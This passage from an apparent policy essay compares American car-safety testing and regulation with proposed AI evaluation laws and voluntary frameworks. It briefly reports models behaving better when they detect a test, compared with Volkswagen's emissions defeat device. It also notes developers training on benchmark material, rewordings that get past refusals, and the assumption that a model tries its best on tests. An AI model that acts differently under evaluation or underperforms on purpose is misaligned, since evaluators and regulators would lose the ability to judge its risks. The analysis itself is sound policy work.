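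Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in the first week of December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test | What a model would need |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | To meet safety standards set by the government |
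| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard |

Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their own AI bill in September. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers principles from Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which made the 1966 safety bill stricter.

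### From voluntary work to law

NHTSA could already issue binding standards when it began rating cars. Its ratings therefore give little support to the hope, often held by people who cite cars, that voluntary AI testing will turn into law in the same way. CAISI could run excellent tests for a decade without gaining the power to require anyone to pass them.

The years before 1966 are a fairer and more encouraging comparison. No federal agency could then regulate the design of cars in general, but engineers still wrote specifications. Many of these entered the government's purchasing rules, and from there the first federal standards.

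The government could use its buying power over AI in a similar way. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump's 5 June 2026 memorandum on the use of AI for national security requires agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These terms are much less specific than the steering-column standard, which set a limit in pounds of force. There is no accepted equivalent for "controllable". If federal buyers developed one, a future regulator could adopt it.

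The early specifications explain what the first car standards contained and why the government could issue them within five months, but not why Congress acted. Nader's campaign and the number of road deaths were more obvious reasons for that. Good voluntary tests might therefore improve an AI law without making one any more likely to pass.

A voluntary programme can also become compulsory in practice without a new law. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order's review periods and its class of trusted partners "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Hashim and colleagues think this has largely happened already, since they describe the MONITOR Act's licences as in effect formalising the administration's current approach.

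If Congress passed that bill, it would be a real case of testing practice becoming law. But it would be hard to use as evidence that compulsion is unnecessary, because developers were cooperating after the government had shown that it could take a model off the market. Many carmakers fitted airbags ahead of the deadline in the 1990s under similar pressure.

### Building the tests before the rules

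The car record gives more support to the idea that testing now makes good rules possible later. In *Chrysler*, a court delayed the airbag rule because NHTSA's crash-test dummy gave inconsistent readings. The rule on electronic stability control (ESC) met little resistance, partly because researchers had already compared thousands of crashes involving cars with and without ESC.

The government is building some capacity of this kind for AI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a system from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

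Exclusive data matters because an AI developer that knows the test questions in advance can train its model on the answers, which raises the score without making the model any safer. Crash tests do not have this problem, since a carmaker that knows its car will hit a wall at 35 mph can use this knowledge only to build a car that does better in that crash. AI evaluators therefore need to keep some of their material secret.

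Binding rules, however, need open procedures so that companies can tell whether they comply. A regulator could meet both needs as examination boards do, by publishing the method, the marking scheme and the pass mark but not the questions. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the whole benchmarking process is classified. In 2025 carmakers won a delay to the pedestrian ratings when NHTSA had not yet published its test procedures, and an AI developer that had to meet a secret pass mark would have a stronger case for delay.

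One reply is that weak tests need not delay an AI law. The court decided *Chrysler* on the wording of the 1966 act, which required standards to use objective terms. Congress could give an AI regulator more room for judgement, and the regulator would probably need some to block dangerous models.

In 2007, NHTSA also worked around a missing test by requiring ESC systems to be capable of correcting a front-wheel skid, without measuring whether they did. The AI companies' December commitments similarly call for a team, an auditor and a set of controls instead of a test result. The drawback is that a company can meet such a requirement with something that works poorly. A safety team might have little influence, just as some side airbags did not protect people well enough to earn a good rating.

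Who can see the evidence also matters. Studies of stability control were persuasive partly because NHTSA and the insurers' institute worked separately and both published findings of large benefits. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems. Private tests can help officials improve those systems, but unpublished results will not settle a public dispute about whether a rule is practicable. Better testing will not always help the case for a rule, either. In November 2026, NHTSA used results from its ratings programme to justify delaying the standard on automatic emergency braking (AEB).

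### Whether pledges put off rules

Critics of voluntary schemes have one good example from cars, the braking pledge, which NHTSA cited in 2017 when it refused to start work on a standard. The rollover star ratings and the camera recommendation are much weaker examples. The ratings came years after NHTSA had dropped its rollover standard, and the recommendation substituted for a delayed rule only briefly.

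The braking case applies only partly to AI, because NHTSA had the power to write a rule and chose to wait. No AI agency has that power, so the accord can delay binding tests only by making Congress less willing to order them. There is little sign of this yet, since the SAFE draft and the MONITOR Act appeared in the same week as the accord's first deadlines. But bills are easy to introduce, and by the time members vote, the companies will be able to say that they already have auditors.

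Supporters of pledges can reply that the braking pledge probably worked about two years faster than a rule would have. Two years is a long time in AI, so a pledge that changed developers' behaviour quickly might be worth some delay to a law.

But unlike the AI accord, the braking pledge had a measurable target, a final date and public progress reports, so anyone could see whether a company was on course. The AI companies have dates for hiring auditors and writing standards, but an outsider cannot yet tell what a successful audit would look like.

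Publishing the August framework would make it more likely that the voluntary scheme prepares for a law instead of delaying one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks for publication so that Congress can draw on the framework as it works "to codify guardrails on frontier AI". In 1966 the government could copy the purchasing rules into law because it had published them. Members of Congress cannot easily do the same with a document they have not seen.

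### Scores and minimum standards

Several car ratings rewarded manufacturers for exceeding a standard that already applied to everyone. The roof-strength standard, for instance, dealt with the cars with the weakest roofs, and the insurers' rating gave makers of cars with stronger roofs a reason to keep strengthening theirs.

The insurers' high-speed offset test changed nearly every car even though there was no matching American standard. But IIHS published its results, so a manufacturer could not hide a weak design.

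AI testing in the United States currently has no legal minimum and no public score. Car buyers respond to safety awards, but AI customers cannot favor the safer model if they do not know which one it is.

Customers may respond to the fact that the government tested a model rather than to the results. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports a worry that the framework will push customers towards "government-approved" closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, and away from open ones that anyone can download. This would create a worse incentive than NHTSA's checkmarks for driver assistance do, because a car has to meet published criteria to get a checkmark, whereas a developer could benefit from taking part in the AI framework even if its model did badly.

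A voluntary scheme also doesn't cover companies that stay out of it, a gap the Congressional Research Service identifies in the order. Equipping 95% of a company's vehicles was a sensible target for automatic braking, because a car without it endangers only the people nearby. For the most severe AI risks, though, a single untested model could cause much of the damage the scheme is meant to prevent. The case for a legal minimum is therefore stronger for AI than it was for most car features.

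### Buying a car and borrowing a model

Crash testers can buy a car without its maker's consent, but only the developer can provide an unreleased AI model. The difference is much smaller once a model is on sale, because evaluators can pay for access like any other customer and could publish ratings without the developer's approval. However, a developer can change a model that runs on its own computers at any time, whereas a car that IIHS has bought stays the same.

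Testing after release may be too late for some risks, because companies use models in their own work before releasing them. Fortune describes this internal use as a recognised blind spot. The framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the government's 30-day review, but this would help only for those 30 days, and only if the developer had submitted the model.

Testing before release also goes beyond what the American government requires for cars, which it regulates through self-certification and recalls. That system would suit some AI models quite well. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or replace it for every user at once, which is far quicker than getting millions of drivers to visit a garage.

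Once people have downloaded a model, however, the developer cannot get the copies back, so there is no practical equivalent of a recall. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open models, yet Fortune reports that companies working with them are unsure whether they can submit their models.

### From one test to another situation

A crash test at 35 mph is useful evidence about a crash at 30 mph, because a structure that can absorb the energy of the faster crash can normally absorb that of the slower one. Stiff front ends are a partial exception, but engineers understand why and can measure the effect.

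AI evaluators have no variable, like speed in a crash test, for measuring how different two requests are to a model. A model may refuse a dangerous request and then comply when someone rewords it, or solve a hard problem and fail at one that most people find easy. Good behaviour on one set of requests is therefore limited evidence of how the model will behave on the next.

Evaluators can sometimes reason from an easier task to a harder one. If a model cannot complete a simplified cyberattack even with help, it probably cannot complete a realistic one alone. This argument can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as long as the model performs as well as it can on the test. It stops working once models can pass the simplified task, and the evaluator then has to show that the model will not misuse an ability it has.

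AI testing has a large advantage over crash testing because it is easier to repeat. NHTSA destroyed 14 Chevrolet Citations to find out how much its readings varied, whereas an evaluator can run a model thousands of times at modest cost. Even thousands of runs may not be enough to detect rare failures. If a model behaves safely in all of n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handled a million similar requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

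That calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A crash laboratory can reproduce the forces in a common type of accident fairly well, but nobody can list in advance everything that millions of people will ask a model to do.

### Harm to other people

Car ratings appeal mainly to self-interest. A buyer who chooses a five-star car is paying to protect the people inside it. NHTSA did not publish results on pedestrian protection until 47 years after its first rating tests.

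Many of the worst harms AI could cause would fall on people who never chose the model. Rozen reports that, days before the framework was ready, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A business choosing a model for its own software work has little reason to pay extra to protect a stranger's network. NHTSA made a similar point about buyers of stability control.

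This weakens the case for relying on public scores but does not eliminate it. Many businesses that buy AI could also be harmed by it, and a customer may not want its name attached to a harmful incident. Car insurers are another reason for hope, because they pay liability claims when drivers harm strangers and so want to reduce that harm.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This might give insurers a reason to test models carefully. However, car insurers can adjust their prices using a steady flow of mostly moderate claims. An insurer would struggle to price an AI disaster that has never happened and could cost more than the company is worth.

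### Counting the harm

The national database of fatal crashes let Kahane check NHTSA's ratings against real deaths, and the agency also learned from accident records that it had overestimated the benefits of airbags. AI evaluators have nothing comparable. Stan reports that the Super Intelligence Force plans a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Such a system would be valuable, but it would depend on companies noticing and reporting their own problems. The crash database draws on records from the police, who have no stake in a carmaker's reputation.

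Better reporting would still leave little evidence on whether AI tests predict the most severe harms. Kahane's study needed hundreds of fatal collisions, whereas a government that tests AI models for catastrophic risks hopes there will never be a catastrophe. Researchers can check the tests against smaller incidents instead, but this works only if those incidents have the same causes as the large ones, which is far from certain. Judging a car's roof by how well it survived minor accidents, for example, would have been misleading.

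### Months and years

NHTSA took most of a decade to update its ratings, and its braking standard may not apply until 2031. An AI developer can release several models in a year, so a detailed test written into a rule could be out of date before it applied to anyone.

Hashim and colleagues criticize the SAFE draft because most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which they call "a very, very long wait". That would be fast by the standards of car regulation, and close to the pace of the first federal standards, most of which applied just under 16 months after President Johnson signed the vehicle safety law in 1966. The government managed this because it could copy existing specifications. An AI regulator could move as quickly only if usable tests were ready when the law passed, which is one of the better arguments for building them now.

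The insurers' institute may be a more useful model than NHTSA for keeping tests up to date, because it can toughen its tests without anyone's permission. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to pass an approved evaluation and letting a technical body revise the questions. But that body might also make the test easier without much public notice, and a slow rule-making process at least makes that harder.

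Rules could change the products in use much faster for AI than for cars, because a developer can update a hosted model for everyone in a day. Stability control is taking decades to reach nearly every car on the road.

### Designing for the test

Some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that the insurers' institute tested. AI developers can similarly train a model on material that resembles a well-known benchmark. In both cases, evaluators can respond by changing the test and checking whether the good result holds.

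An AI model may also behave better when it detects a test, whereas a car's structure responds to a wall in the same way whether or not the crash is a test. Evaluators have found statements in models' written reasoning that a situation looks artificial or is probably a test. A new test will not reveal the worse behaviour if the model detects that test too.

The car industry has a close parallel, though in emissions rather than crash safety. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and turn up the pollution controls during the test. Researchers had found the discrepancy by attaching instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where the cars emitted far more pollution.

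Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model could learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. But evaluators would need to catch the problem in much the same way, by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. The developer holds most of the records of real use, so even an evaluator with full access to the model would depend on the developer for half of the comparison.

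### Who should do the testing

People interested in the car precedent disagree about what to build. Frazier wants an independent consortium to measure AI models. Trout and colleagues would rely on insurers, and Weil would make liability insurance compulsory so that the people judging a model have money at stake. Ball and Frazier based their case for voluntary government testing on the administration's lack of authority. The export controls in June complicate that case, since officials blocked two models without any testing law. But the power to block a product does not replace a public standard that sets requirements for every developer.

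The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the current framework and adding outside assessors. It argues that because the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, nobody outside can catch a mistake. It suggests that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and relevant staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

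The car record only partly supports the objection. NHTSA also both writes its standards and decides whether cars meet them, and the standards are still useful. But NHTSA publishes its rules and test procedures, invites comments and must defend itself in court when a company sues. Secrecy seems to be a bigger weakness of the AI framework than the NSA's double role. The proposed assessors would also rely on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so although they would be independent of the companies, they would be much less independent of the government.

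The bills in Congress differ on who should evaluate AI models. The SAFE draft would put government evaluators inside companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. NHTSA's compliance checks offer a compromise, because private laboratories run the tests but the agency chooses the cars and pays for the testing.

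Under the September accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. The closest parallel in car safety is that IIHS accepts some manufacturers' test data, but IIHS can still buy the car and crash it. An auditor that finds a serious problem in an unreleased model depends on the developer for access to the model, and probably for its next contract. A law that allows private evaluators could reduce this conflict of interest by letting the regulator assign them and set their fees.
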